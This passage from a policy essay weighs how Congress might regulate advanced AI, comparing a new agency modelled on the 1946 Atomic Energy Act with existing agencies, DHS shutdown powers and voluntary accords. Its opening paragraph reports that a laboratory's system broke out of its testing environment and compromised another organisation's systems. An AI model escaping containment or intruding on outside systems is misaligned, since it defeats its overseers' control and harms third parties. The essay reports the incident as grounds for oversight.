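The wait would also not cover what happens inside the companies. Rep. George Whitesides' office says in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the public does not always see the most advanced systems at the largest laboratories. One such system broke out of its testing environment during an internal evaluation and compromised another organisation's systems. A delay that begins when a model is ready for sale would not have prevented this.

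Requiring a wait for every model would be stricter than the 1946 Act, which required a report on each new kind of use, after which the AEC could have licensed many companies for it. The closest equivalent for AI would start the waiting period when a model first showed a new class of ability. Congress might choose abilities such as doing AI research without human help, breaking into well-defended computer networks, or giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have introduced a bill to monitor progress on the first of these.

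Most, and perhaps all, of Google's four models would then have avoided the wait. If AI gained two new classes of ability in a year, the agency would write two reports for the whole industry, few enough that members of Congress might read them. The rule could also cover use inside the company, since a new ability, rather than a sale, would start the wait.

Every developer would face the same wait, so the first company to reach a new ability would lose some of its lead while rivals caught up. This would make racing to be first less rewarding, but it would also give the company a strong reason to argue that its model had not crossed the line. Abilities tend to improve gradually, so the argument would often be hard to settle, and the agency would need its own tests and access to models before release. If users discovered the ability only after a model was on sale, it would be too late for a wait,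 and the agency would need the power to withdraw the model.

Congress might not have the final say either, because a president who wanted the technology in use could veto a law that blocked it. For more control over the most dangerous abilities, Congress could keep them illegal until it voted to allow them. The 1946 Act did this for private power reactors.

### The case for existing agencies

Opponents of a new agency think existing laws and lighter rules can deal with most of the danger. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, Londono argues that light rules can address the main concerns without giving up innovation, and notes that any bill has to survive a veto. In *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), written for the Center for Data Innovation, Daniel Castro sees a choice between a coalition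 that would constrain AI and one that would strengthen American leadership and speed up adoption.

Jacobs, a sponsor of the ATOMIC Act, has also introduced a bill that relies on existing agencies. *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bill to Hold AI Accountable* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a common framework for writing rules when AI is likely to contribute to violations of current federal law, for example in hiring, lending, housing or health care. The officials who enforce those laws already understand the fields, and they would not have to wait for Congress to create a new department. This approach is well suited to a biased hiring program but less so to a model that escapes from a laboratory, because no existing agency is responsible for supervising how companies train and test their models.

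Congress could give that job to an existing department. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order major AI companies to shut down, suspend or slow models that the government considers an unacceptable risk. The companies would have to maintain the technical ability to comply. The power to give these orders is stronger than any power in the ATOMIC Act.

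But someone at the department would have to know when to use it. The AEC inherited the experts it needed, while Homeland Security would have to hire people who can judge an advanced model, most of whom work for AI companies. A new agency would have the same difficulty, though it might attract better applicants if AI were its only subject.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. ArcaMax reports that Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models. On 29 September he announced an accord in which several large companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board supervision. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that it has no effective means of enforcement.

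Reactor owners set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island, and their example offers some support for self-policing. But that body worked alongside the NRC, which could close a plant, and companies that ignored the industry's inspectors could expect trouble from government inspectors. The White House accord has no such regulator behind it.

A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to ArcaMax. Federal law also overrode the states on reactor safety, but it required a federal agency to approve every plant. If Congress overrides the states on AI without giving a federal body similar powers, developers could face fewer binding rules than they do now.

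Supporters of light rules can fairly say that if those rules failed, Congress could create an agency later. But Congress would then be dealing with richer companies and more users, who would have more to lose from a strict regulator.
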